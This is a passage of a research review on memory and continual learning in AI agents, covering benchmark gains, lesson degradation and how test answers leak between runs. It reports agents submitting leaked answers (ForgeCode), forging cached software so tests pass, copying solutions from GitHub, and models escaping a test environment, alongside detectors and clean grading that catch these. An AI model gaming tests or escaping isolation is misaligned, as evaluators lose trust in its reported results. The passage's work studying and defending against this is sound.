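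The agent solved 76 tasks in all three fresh runs without memory, but with memory it failed about 3% of its runs on these tasks, or 115 runs across the five systems and three kinds of history. Most often, it applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage of the process, sometimes after finding the correct file. In other cases, the old solution relied on assumptions that no longer held, the agent changed more than the task required, or it kept following the memory after tests had contradicted it.

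Chen and colleagues also tried giving the agent the complete trajectories of earlier tasks. It needed about 34% fewer steps than without memory and produced 28% fewer output tokens, mainly because it searched and read fewer files. But the prompt was much longer. On tasks the agent usually failed, input rose from 6.5 million tokens without memory to 16.3 million with related history and 32.9 million with a longer history of the repository. With that longer history, the success rate on tasks it usually solved fell from 94% to 90%.

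The selected memories in the five systems avoided this extra input but saved few steps. The summaries evidently left out useful details from the records, such as which files the agent had inspected and which tests had failed. However, all these results come from Claude Code with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so another agent might make better use of the summaries.

### Do the gains accumulate?

If an agent accumulates useful lessons, it should do better after a long sequence of related tasks than when it attempts each task alone. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. It ordered the tasks from easier to harder and prioritized those likely to help with later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skills.

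Three models attempted each sequence, making 15 combinations of model and field. Guan and colleagues report that working in sequence improved scores in 14 of them, or 13 if tasks where the agent failed to produce a valid answer in either condition are included. The gains varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 0.379 to 0.614 on healthcare tasks but only from 0.718 to 0.723 on office tasks.

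To check whether the skills were responsible for the gains, the researchers also ran agents that kept their earlier conversations and feedback but did not maintain a library of skills. They did this in three fields with two models. Averaged over the six combinations, the scores were 0.465 for separate tasks, 0.569 with earlier conversations and feedback, and 0.568 with skills. Experience clearly helped, but turning it into skills added no further gain on average.

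Skills helped with some tasks that needed a fixed procedure or a precise output, while plain context was often better for open-ended work. Simply retrieving old trajectories isn't necessarily a good substitute for keeping the whole context. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, its creators said retrieval had done worse in preliminary tests.

Some of the improvement may also be less general than it looks. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 85.7% with either skills or plain context. Feedback may have taught it the expected form of the answers as well as how to solve the problems. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, collected more skills than the stronger ones but reused them less, so the number of stored skills is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned.

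#### When old lessons get in the way

A memory store can keep old lessons that retraining might overwrite. However, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent still has to find the right lesson, and that a larger store makes irrelevant results more likely. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) measured this problem with two metrics from neural network research.

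Suppose an agent practises task A and then task B. Forward transfer is the effect of having practised A on its later performance on B:

FWT = success on B after A and B − success on B after B only

Backward transfer is the effect of practising B on its performance on A:

BWT = success on A after A and B − success on A after A only

A negative FWT means old experience has made the new task harder to learn. A negative BWT means the agent has become worse at the old task. Researchers call this forgetting, even if every old lesson is still in the store.

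In the ALFWorld household simulation, task A was to put an object somewhere and task B was to put a clean object somewhere. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, task A involved various actions with objects and doors, while task B was to find an object. The agent practised 200 examples of each task and then attempted new examples. Its store contained either complete trajectories or insights that a model had drawn from them. The success rates on task B were:

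| Environment and memory | No memory | After B only | After A and B | FWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, trajectories | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld, insights | 54% | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI, trajectories | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| BabyAI, insights | 49% | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

Trajectories from task A hurt performance because they resembled the new task but lacked something important. In ALFWorld, they showed the agent how to pick up an object and put it down without cleaning it. Compared with a store containing only task B's trajectories, adding task A's lowered success by 26.1 points on examples the agent failed without memory and raised it by 4.6 points on examples it could already solve.

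Hu and colleagues conclude that insights are safer to reuse on a different task. That seems right for the change from task A to task B, but positive transfer doesn't always mean a better agent. In ALFWorld, insights and trajectories scored almost the same after both tasks (72.0% and 71.0%). The best result, 80.5%, came from using trajectories from task B alone. If the harness can tell the tasks apart, keeping detailed records in a separate store for each task may be better.

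In another experiment, the researchers stored each insight separately instead of grouping those from one run, and FWT in BabyAI rose from 9 to 15 points. The 15-point gain took the agent from 32% to 47%, still below the 49% it achieved without memory. Reporting FWT without the underlying scores would make the worse design look better.

When the agent practised task B first and A second, its success on B fell by 5.5 points in ALFWorld and 4.0 in BabyAI with trajectories. With insights, it fell by 3.5 points in ALFWorld but rose by 3.5 in BabyAI. These are small differences on tests of 100 examples, so they give only a rough idea of how much forgetting to expect.

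As a possible remedy, *LifeMem* (2026) describes a system that groups runs with similar workflows before drawing lessons from them, so that a skill for one environment doesn't pick up irrelevant details from another.

#### Improving an improved agent

Developers can also use finished runs to revise the agent's prompt or the code of its harness. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether programs that make such revisions can build on their earlier work. Each program had 200 practice runs to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers tested each resulting agent on these tasks and on 10 new ones, then gave each program another 200 runs on all 22.

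They compared GEPA, which rewrites prompts, with Meta Harness, which edits the harness code, and RELAI-VCL, their own company's product. RELAI-VCL can change prompts, code, memory or skills, but it rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could solve before. The final agent attempted each task twice, and the reported percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

| Agent | 12 original tasks after phase 1 | 10 new tasks after phase 1 | All 22 tasks after phase 2 |
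|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

The figures for new tasks come from subtracting the results on the original tasks from the combined score. For RELAI-VCL, the result matches the 65% the researchers report.

GEPA improved the agent on the original tasks but seems to have made it worse on the new ones. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after phase 1, with named lessons for individual tasks and details that applied only to them. After phase 2, the prompt had 195 lines and the agent did much better on all 22 tasks, but by then GEPA had tuned the prompt on all of them. The gains may have come from learning the benchmark's tasks individually.

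Meta Harness made more general repairs, such as better detection of when a command had finished. These repairs helped with new tasks, but the agent's score fell after the second round. RELAI-VCL was the only program to do well at each stage. The researchers argue that gains accumulate when a program rejects changes that break existing abilities.

The experiment is too small to establish this sensible idea. On the new tasks alone, RELAI-VCL had one fewer success than Meta Harness. After phase 2, it had only two more successes than GEPA. RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the agent than either of the other two, so its safeguard may not explain its advantage. Testing RELAI-VCL with the safeguard switched off would show the safeguard's effect more directly.

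#### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam* tests longer professional work in 120 series of five related assignments. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one condition, it can submit its work only once. In the other, an agent that fails receives detailed feedback and can submit a revised version.

In both conditions, agents could keep their memory from one assignment to the next. The second condition also gave them another chance at the same assignment, with an explanation of what was wrong. It raised the share of assignments completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. This isn't a warm-start gain, because agents could carry memory over in both conditions.

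The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of assignments and 23.3% of full series, even with feedback. These totals are low partly because one failure ends the series. They are close to what an agent would achieve with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached, which is 45.8% of assignments and 23.7% of full series. The totals therefore don't clearly show that the agent improved as it went along, though later assignments may be harder, which could hide any improvement.

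### The studies side by side

The gains in the following table use different scales and can't be ranked by size. "Points" are percentage points unless the table says otherwise.

| Study | Overlap between lessons and test | Feedback used for learning | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | Same tasks | Trajectories, with or without verifier logs | +9 points without logs, +15.7 with them | Apparently one run per task; own product |
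| Tablan and colleagues | Same tasks, four attempts | Verdict, with or without the correct actions | 1.6 times the baseline with verdicts, 2.6 times with corrections | Corrections contain the solution; own product |
| Li and colleagues | Same games, half with changed details | Observations and scores from the game | +1.2 to +16.1 on the game scale, compared with keeping nothing | Some methods may play better for reasons other than memory |
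| Abaskohi and colleagues | Different problems, same or other benchmark | Evaluator's scores and reports | 4.8% and 6.7% from the same benchmark; 1.8% and 2.9% from the other | Extra model calls not counted; doubtful cold figures |
| Chen and colleagues | Earlier tasks in the same repository | Trajectories of the earlier tasks | +4.6 points on usually failed tasks, +0.9 on usually solved ones, with related history | One combination of agent and model |
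| Guan and colleagues | Earlier tasks in the same field | Evaluator's feedback after each task | About +0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1, with or without skills | Agents may have learned answer formats |
| Hu and colleagues | Practice on another task before the tested one | Own trajectories or insights from them | −9.5 to +15.0 points on task B from practising A first | Two simple environments and small tests |
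| Wang and colleagues, on agent optimisers | 10 new tasks after practice on 12 others | Repeated practice runs with a verifier | −15 to +20 points on the new tasks | Only 20 attempts on new tasks; own product |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Same assignment, after a failed submission | Detailed feedback and one revision | Median of +5.3 points | No comparison with cleared memory |

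## When test answers travel between runs

Letta's agent gained more on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when its skills were based on verifier logs as well as trajectories. The logs may have produced better lessons, or they may have revealed what the verifier expected, and the scores alone don't show which. The same problem applies to any memory store built from test tasks, because the agent can then score well by recalling stored information instead of solving the task.

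In the shop example, a lesson that included the March total would let a later agent pass the same task without opening the orders.

Test answers can carry over between runs without anyone intending it. Extraction prompts often ask for concrete advice, and a value that turned a failure into a pass looks like a detail worth keeping.

### How answers get from one run to another

| Route | How the answer travels | Does resetting the container stop it? |
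|---|---|---|
| Lessons | The extraction step copies a solution into the store | No, because the store is outside the container |
| Verifier logs | A log prints the expected result and a lesson repeats it | No, once the lesson is in the store |
| Leftover files | Outputs, edits or git history remain where the next agent works | Yes, unless the original image contains them |
| Shared caches | Several containers use the same downloaded or computed files | Only if the reset also clears the cache |
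| Public web | Someone publishes a solution or trajectory and a later agent finds it | No |

A case from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard seems to involve several of these routes. In March 2026, an agent called ForgeCode ranked first with a pass rate of 81.8%. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined its 364 passing trajectories with Meerkat, an auditing agent that groups similar trajectories and looks for evidence across them.

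One task was to find which text-embedding model led a Scandinavian leaderboard in August 2025. ForgeCode's agent searched the web, but its research didn't support the answer it eventually gave. It then opened an AGENTS.md file that recorded an earlier run's failure, that run's wrong answer and the expected answer. The agent submitted the expected answer and "verified" it against the same file. In another task, the agent had to work out from a dataset how several variables depended on one another. In all five passing runs, it wrote down the correct six links without analysing the data, and it attributed them to its "guidelines". The trajectories don't show the text of those guidelines, so the evidence for this task is less direct.

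These two tasks account for nine passing runs. If ForgeCode attempted each of the 89 tasks five times, as its pass rate suggests, counting those nine runs as failures would lower the rate only to 79.8%. Stein and colleagues also estimate a much larger drop. The agent mentioned the file or project guidelines in 110 of the passing runs. Wherever it referred to the file, they replaced ForgeCode's result with that of another harness using the same model. This lowered the pass rate to 71.7%, which would have put ForgeCode in 14th place. The estimate probably overstates the effect of leaked answers, because many of the files seem to have held ordinary advice, such as how to install software.

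The team that runs Terminal-Bench confirms that the file contained solutions in several runs, and has rescored those runs to zero. Stein and colleagues blame the developers for supplying the answers, but the team says ForgeCode's agent writes the file itself at the start of a run and sometimes downloaded the solution from the internet. In either case, the agent passed with an answer it hadn't worked out.

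The team names two other entries whose harnesses carried test material. OpenBlock's OB-1 had encrypted solutions inside the agent program. QuantFlow's Pilot uploaded each task's tests as part of its setup, which QuantFlow says was an accident. The team removed both from the leaderboard. OpenBlock has apologised publicly, and QuantFlow may resubmit.

Coding benchmarks have had trouble with public solutions and git history for longer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a benchmark of 731 software tasks after a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the copied passes depended on access to the answer. The model could apparently solve the rest without it, though it may have memorised some of the fixes in training.

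Dan and colleagues also found agents tampering with a cache. When an agent couldn't download software that its solution needed, it sometimes forged a copy in the cache where the programming tools look for that software. The run could then pass because of the forgery. If later runs used the same cache, they would also have the forged copy.

#### Answers on the public web

Test answers can be easy to find online. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, ran two web searches for each of 20 software tasks. Of the 40 searches, 7 led directly to the solution and 23 to part of it. These results come from one search service on one day, and they don't show that any tested agent would have searched for the answers.

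The effect of web access on scores varies widely. Open access raised scores by about 20 points in MemDev-Bench, but the effect was tiny on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that an improved detector flagged 11 answers the agents reached in an unintended way. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

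Earlier runs can add to the test answers available online. Terminal-Bench now requires developers to submit the trajectory of every passing run, which helps outsiders check the scores. But a published trajectory contains a working solution, which a later agent with web access might find.

Yang and colleagues also audited nine benchmark setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across several fields. For each setup, they checked whether answers could have leaked through training data, searches during the run, or the harness. They couldn't rule out any of these three routes in any setup. They confirmed leaks in four setups, all through the harness. Since a possible leak may not have happened, these findings don't show how many scores were too high.

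### What pass and fail results give away

A store can reveal an answer even if no lesson contains it. Suppose a task asks for a buffer whose size must be a whole number from 1 to 16. The correct size is 11, but the agent has no way to work that out. An agent that guesses at random passes one run in 16, or about 6%.

Suppose the store keeps every guess and its result. If the verifier reports only an overall pass or fail, each failure eliminates one option. The chance of at least one pass is 50% after eight runs and 100% after 16, compared with 40% and 64% for an agent that guesses without this record.

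More detailed results reveal the value much faster. Suppose the verifier runs two tests, one for whether the buffer is large enough and one for whether it is no larger than necessary, and the store keeps both results:

| Run | Guess | Large enough? | No larger than necessary? | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Fail | Pass | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | Pass | Fail | 9, 10, 11 |
| 3 | 10 | Fail | Pass | 11 |
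| 4 | 11 | Pass | Pass | |

The agent always guesses near the middle of the remaining range, so it needs at most five runs whatever the hidden value, and about 3.4 on average. From run 4 onwards it passes every time. The warm-start gain is 94 points, but the agent still doesn't know how to choose a buffer size for a different program.

A test log that prints the expected value reveals the answer immediately. A list of failed tests reveals only part of it, but those parts add up over repeated runs. How much of Letta's extra gain came from leaked answers depends on what its logs contained and what the skill writer kept.

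#### Overfitting to a reused test

Even an overall score leaks information about the correct answers if developers can test often enough. On a test with 100 yes-or-no questions, a developer could submit 101 sheets of random answers and receive a score for each. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, and answers each question by majority vote across all the sheets. The final sheet gets about 79 questions right on average, even if the developer never reads the questions. On 100 new questions, the same method would get about 50 right if the developer received no new scores.

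Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes an attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions. Their remedy is for the leaderboard to announce a new score only if it beats the submitter's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat that previous best. In the same year, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", in which a program compares each result on the practice data with the result on the test data. If the two roughly agree, the developer sees only the practice result. Otherwise, the developer sees the test result with random noise added.

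Both methods limit what each submission reveals, but they help little with a public agent benchmark because developers can run the verifier on their own computers as often as they like. A store updated with each task's result also receives far more information than a leaderboard score would provide.

Few developers would use the majority-vote trick on purpose, but selecting lessons by their results is a milder version of it. If a system tries many lessons on the same test tasks and keeps those that preceded a pass, it will keep some by luck. Its score on those tasks will then be too high, even if every lesson looks like harmless general advice.

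### Contamination acquired during a run

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which countermeasures fail to stop it. In direct contamination, the test questions were in the model's training data. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but not the other four types. In derivative contamination, the model trained on the source material for the questions, such as published medical cases. In temporal contamination, the model trained on data from after the event it is supposed to predict. In distributional contamination, the questions are new but follow such a familiar pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning.

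The fifth type is acquired contamination, where the agent obtains the answer during the test. It has three levels:

- **5a, environmental:** the answer is already in the test environment, for example in the git history or in files left in the container.
- **5b, retrieval:** the agent finds the answer on the web.
- **5c, adversarial:** the agent breaks through the isolation around the test.

The evidence for level 5c is a single incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and got into another company's systems.

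A benchmark's creators can, at least in principle, check for the other four types of contamination when they release it, because those depend on how the test relates to the training data. Acquired contamination depends on what an agent does during a particular run. On the same benchmark, an agent without web access can get a clean score while one that finds the answers online gets a contaminated score. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that whoever publishes a score must certify each run for acquired contamination. They don't accept telling the agent not to look for answers as a control, because the certificate would then depend on the agent obeying.

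Acquired contamination differs from tricks that affect only the grading. An agent that finds the expected value has learned something about the answer. Making the verifier report a pass, as with the forged software in SWE-Bench Pro, doesn't teach the agent anything about the answer. Isolation and transcript review address leaked answers, but forged passes require a better verifier.

The argument for certifying each run is convincing, but a warm start also requires checking earlier runs. A memory store in a mounted directory would seem to fall under level 5a, yet the answer may have entered it weeks earlier, in a run that nobody counted as part of the test. The scored run's trajectory might show the agent opening a lesson about buffer sizes, but a reviewer would need the lesson's provenance and the earlier runs' trajectories to tell whether it came from the same task.

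### When learning from the test is legitimate

Suppose the shop's agent totals the orders every month and an accountant rejects any wrong total. If the agent remembers the rejections and makes fewer mistakes, it has become better at its job. The definition that Angulo and colleagues use allows for this, because it counts earlier access as contamination only if the access lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability. If a developer claims that the agent improves on tasks it repeats, remembering feedback is part of that ability. Wiping the agent's memory before the test would also understate how well it works in practice. On this view, Letta's experiment was a fair test of what it was meant to measure.

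Scores from agents that reuse test answers can mislead, because most readers take a benchmark score as evidence of how an agent would do on tasks it hasn't seen. They also compare it with the scores of agents that started without knowledge from earlier runs. Terminal-Bench's rules treat giving an agent information about specific tasks as cheating. Using skills written from runs on the same 89 tasks would seem to break this rule in a leaderboard submission, though it is reasonable in an experiment on memory.

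Retesting on the same data can mislead even when the claim concerns only repeated work. A lesson containing the March total won't help with next month's orders, but one about the date format will. Both would earn full marks in a second run on the March file, so the tester has to keep the task and change the orders to tell them apart. Angulo and colleagues recommend much the same check for distributional contamination, which is to change the names and numbers without changing the ability being tested, then report the scores on both versions.

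Researchers can legitimately claim that an agent has improved on recurring tasks if they test it on the same task with new details and report where the feedback came from. To claim general ability, they have to use lessons from tasks other than those in the test.

### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to use disjoint tasks, so that no lesson comes from a task in the test. This prevents an agent from recalling its own solution. But two tasks with different names can still share an answer, so MemDev-Bench also removed earlier tasks that revealed the solution to a later one. Disjoint tasks also don't stop web searches, and developers can still overfit by adjusting the store after seeing each test score.

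A developer could instead delete any answers the lessons contain, but searching for exact matches isn't enough to find them all. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which rephrased test questions escaped filters that looked for matching text, and training on those questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. In the buffer example, the first three records together reveal the number 11, but a search for 11 would find nothing because they contain only the guesses 8, 12 and 10. Deleting every lesson that came from a test task is safer, and provenance records make it possible, but this also removes sound advice and amounts to using disjoint tasks.

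#### Reading the transcripts

Transcript review looks for signs that an agent found its answer instead of working it out. People can't read thousands of long trajectories, so evaluators increasingly use models to do it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a detector called HackDetect and tests it on 53 trajectories that people had already labelled. Of 38 runs in which the agent copied from a source, HackDetect caught 29. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 12 runs in which the agent had derived the answer itself. (The other three runs involved memorised answers, which were outside its scope.)

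HackDetect's alarms were correct 94% of the time, but more than two thirds of the runs it was tested on involved copying. If only 5% had, and the detector made errors at the same rates, about four in five alarms would be false. Twelve clean runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, but the calculation shows why someone still has to check flagged runs by hand.

Meerkat's results also depended on the model it ran on. It found both of ForgeCode's leaked answers with Claude Opus 4.6, one with GPT-5.4 and neither with GPT-5.4-mini. Any reviewer can examine only what the trajectory records. Many of the Terminal-Bench trajectories were cut short or summarised, and some left out text that the harness had put in the prompt. A warm start can deliver lessons through such text, so reviewers need a copy of everything the harness inserted.

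Terminal-Bench now has an agent review all passing runs in each submission, and developers can challenge its findings. NIST, the US standards institute, expects cheating to become a larger threat if more capable models find new ways to cheat, and it calls for shared detection methods.

#### Grading in a clean container

In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the verifier ran in the same container that the agent had just used, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the grade. SWE-Bench Pro V2 separates the two:

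1. The agent works in a container whose git history doesn't include the fix. It can connect to the model but to nothing else.
2. The harness saves the agent's changes to the code as a patch.
3. It applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original container.
4. The verifier runs there, and only this result counts.

Dan and colleagues found several solutions with forged software that passed in the agent's container and failed in the clean one. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The new setup's network restrictions blocked all of these attempts.

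The creators acknowledge two gaps. The method can't remove solutions that a model memorised in training, and a forgery inside the patch still reaches the clean container, so they check patches separately. Warm starts add a third gap, because the agent can copy the correct patch from a lesson that contains it. The copied patch will pass in a clean container like any other correct solution, since clean grading removes leftover files but doesn't detect how the agent came to know the answer.

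#### Disclosure

Angulo and colleagues propose a form to accompany each published score. It has four fields: results for different groups of tasks, the harness and the number of attempts, the controls for each type of contamination, and whether others can generate new versions of the test. For each type, the developer enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The "unknown" option matters because outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model trained on.

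A developer can claim that acquired contamination is controlled only if it is controlled at every level that applies. In one of the form's examples, the developer had turned off the network, reviewed the transcripts and entered "controlled". But nobody had monitored whether the isolation held, so by the form's rules the entry should be "unknown".

Two outside coders examined system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports to see what developers already disclose. Acquired contamination could apply to 21 of the 38 documents in the final count. Of those 21, eight (38%) at least mentioned it and one (5%) addressed it fully. None of the 38 documents addressed all five types of contamination.

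When the coders rated 29 documents for acquired contamination, they gave the same code only 55% of the time. Their weighted kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.48. Ten of the 18 disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether this type of contamination could apply. One of the researchers settled the disputed cases, so the 5% depends partly on that person's judgement. In Yang and colleagues' audit, two coders also initially agreed on only four of nine judgements about whether a leak had occurred.

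Angulo and colleagues have since added explicit rules for when each level applies, but haven't tested them. The form also relies on developers to report honestly. A warm score would need more details that outsiders could check: a copy of the store as it was before the test, a list of the tasks that supplied its lessons, and the kind of feedback the agent received on them.

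## Wrong and stale lessons

Lessons in a memory store can mislead later runs if they are wrong, out of date or applied to the wrong task, even when the store contains no test answers or instructions from an attacker.

### How a wrong lesson returns

In this invented case, an agent has to fix a bug in a repository whose tests download a small data file.

1. The agent fixes the bug and runs the tests. The download times out, but the log reports only that a worker process stopped.
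2. The agent changes a setting so that the tests run in one process instead of eight. By then the network has recovered, and the tests pass.
3. After the run, a model writes the lesson "If the tests stop at start-up, run them in one process."
4. In a later run, the download times out again. The harness retrieves the lesson, the agent follows it, and the tests pass on the second attempt, as they would have done anyway.
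5. The model now has two successful runs with the same step, so it writes a broader rule: "Always run this repository's tests in one process."
6. A developer notices that the tests have become slow and deletes the rule. Both trajectories are still in the store, so the next round of summarising produces the rule again.

The verifier correctly confirmed the bug fix but never tested the setting. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) explains that a successful trajectory can include useless or harmful actions, and that a passed check supports only the property it tested. A failed check doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of the failure. Requiring two successes, as LLMA-Mem does, would not have kept the lesson out. The agent in the second run changed the setting because of the lesson, so its success was not independent evidence.

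### Agents repeat what they retrieve

A wrong lesson does harm only if the agent acts on it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that agents do so readily. The more a new task resembles the one in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the recorded output, a tendency they call experience-following.

They tested three agents, mostly with the model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks from network traffic. Each agent attempted between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, with one to four similar records from memory in its context. The researchers gave every version of an agent the same 100 or 180 records to start with, but varied the rule for adding new ones. The success rates were:

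| Runs added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those with a correct result | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every run to memory gave worse results than adding none. In the driving test, even adding only the runs a language model had approved lowered the score. The driving agent ended with almost the same number of records under the two selective rules (1,161 and 1,178), but its success rates differed by 14 points, so the quality of the records mattered much more than their number.

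Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so similar outputs alone don't prove that an agent is copying. The table is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same and only the stored records differed. However, the best rule used the benchmark's correct answers in place of a human reviewer, and few deployed agents have such a reliable check.

Xiong and colleagues also found that some records repeatedly led to poor results on tasks that looked similar. They recommend deleting records that agents rarely retrieve or that have a poor history when retrieved. Combining deletion with selective addition raised success by an average of 10 points over keeping everything.

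### When summarising makes a store worse

A store of lessons can deteriorate even if every run it came from was sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models useful experience to summarise and found that the lessons often got worse as the models kept updating them.

Their clearest test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then went through them repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and updated its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of them. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles in a single pass, it still solved every one.

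The starting score of 100% exaggerates the fall, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved. A larger test, on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least some of the time, gives a fairer figure. The model's average over ten runs fell only slightly after one round of updates, from 58.5% without memory to 55.1%, but after ten rounds it was 38.5%, 20 points lower than without memory.

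On other benchmarks, the lessons often helped at first. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with Agent Workflow Memory completed 64% of 50 test tasks when its workflows came from 8 examples. With 128 examples, it completed 20%, the same as without memory. One stored workflow had made the agent more likely to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting that workflow raised the score.

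Stronger models declined too. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own memories in the coding harness OpenCode. All four improved at first, then lost 10 to 22 points from their peak by step 400. Compared with their scores without memory, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points lower, GLM 5.2 finished level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points higher. Measuring from the peak overstates the loss somewhat, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Context length doesn't seem to have caused the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

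The researchers also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated the store:

| Permitted updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing older ones | 70.0% |
| Keep raw trajectories, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting old lessons the most damaging step, since allowing it lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 43.2%. Showing the model its old lessons while it wrote new ones lowered accuracy almost as much, from 70.0% to 50.0%. An early mistake can apparently distort later lessons even if the model never edits the earlier ones.

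The researchers describe three ways summarising can go wrong. The model may combine runs that don't belong together, or drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. If it sees only a narrow set of examples, it may also write lessons that fit those but fail on slight variations.

These findings seem to conflict with ReasoningBank's results, where short lessons did better than stored trajectories. This may be because ReasoningBank only appends lessons and never rewrites them. Summaries also did well in a few of Zhang and colleagues' own comparisons, and the researchers accept that an agent can't keep adding full trajectories to its context forever. They recommend keeping the trajectories as evidence and summarising selectively. In their tests, agents that could choose whether to summarise mostly kept the raw examples and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise at every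 step.

### Errors that survive deletion

The invented case showed a drawback of keeping trajectories. The agent's actions in them may reflect a wrong lesson, and a model that summarises them may write that lesson again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. It differs from ordinary reuse because the error returns in a newly written lesson, even if someone has deleted the original.

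The Anti-Persistence memory design keeps trajectories and outcomes but throws away the advice drawn from them after each run. For every new task, the agent retrieves relevant trajectories and either reads them directly or has a model turn them into temporary guidance. The guidance can describe successful actions, set out a broader strategy, or warn against past mistakes.

To choose among these four modes, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each mode m a score:

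U(m) = r̄(m) + c √(ln N / n_m)

N is the number of similar tasks, n_m is how many of them used mode m, and r̄(m) is the average reward in those that did, weighted toward more similar and recent tasks. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if the mode needed an extra model call. The square-root term raises the score of modes with few trials, so the system keeps testing them. With c = 0.5, a mode used in two of ten similar tasks gets a bonus of 0.54.

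In a constructed example, Wang and colleagues apply this rule to heating an egg and putting it on a table. Warnings have an average reward of 0.65 and so score 1.19, while using the trajectories directly scores 0.64. The system therefore has a model write warnings, such as "do not heat an object before picking it up", from similar failures. After the run, it saves the trajectory and outcome and deletes the warnings.

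The researchers compared this design with others on ScienceWorld, the set of simulated science experiments. Agents practised on some versions of each task and then attempted 60 unseen ones. The success rates, averaged over three repeats, were:

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 27.2% | 44.2% |
| Trajectories | 20.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Stored lessons | 18.9% | 34.0% | 46.7% |
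| Trajectories and stored lessons (joint memory) | 7.2% | 36.3% | 56.3% |
| Anti-Persistence | 30.6% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

With Llama-4-Scout, joint memory did worse than no memory, while Anti-Persistence more than tripled the success rate. With Gemma-4-31B, joint memory beat Anti-Persistence by 2.2 points, or about one task in 60, but Anti-Persistence's score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the order could easily have been different.

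Llama-4-Scout averaged only about 1.2 model calls per task with joint memory, compared with 5.3 when it had only trajectories. Many of its joint-memory runs may have ended almost immediately, and the researchers have not established why. Its poor result with joint memory may therefore have little to do with errors in its lessons.

A more direct comparison used the same system but stored the temporary guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it. This lowered success on ALFWorld, the household simulation, from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout and from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Both models also did worse on WebShop. However, the loss could have come from reusing bad advice directly, rather than from errors carried into new lessons.

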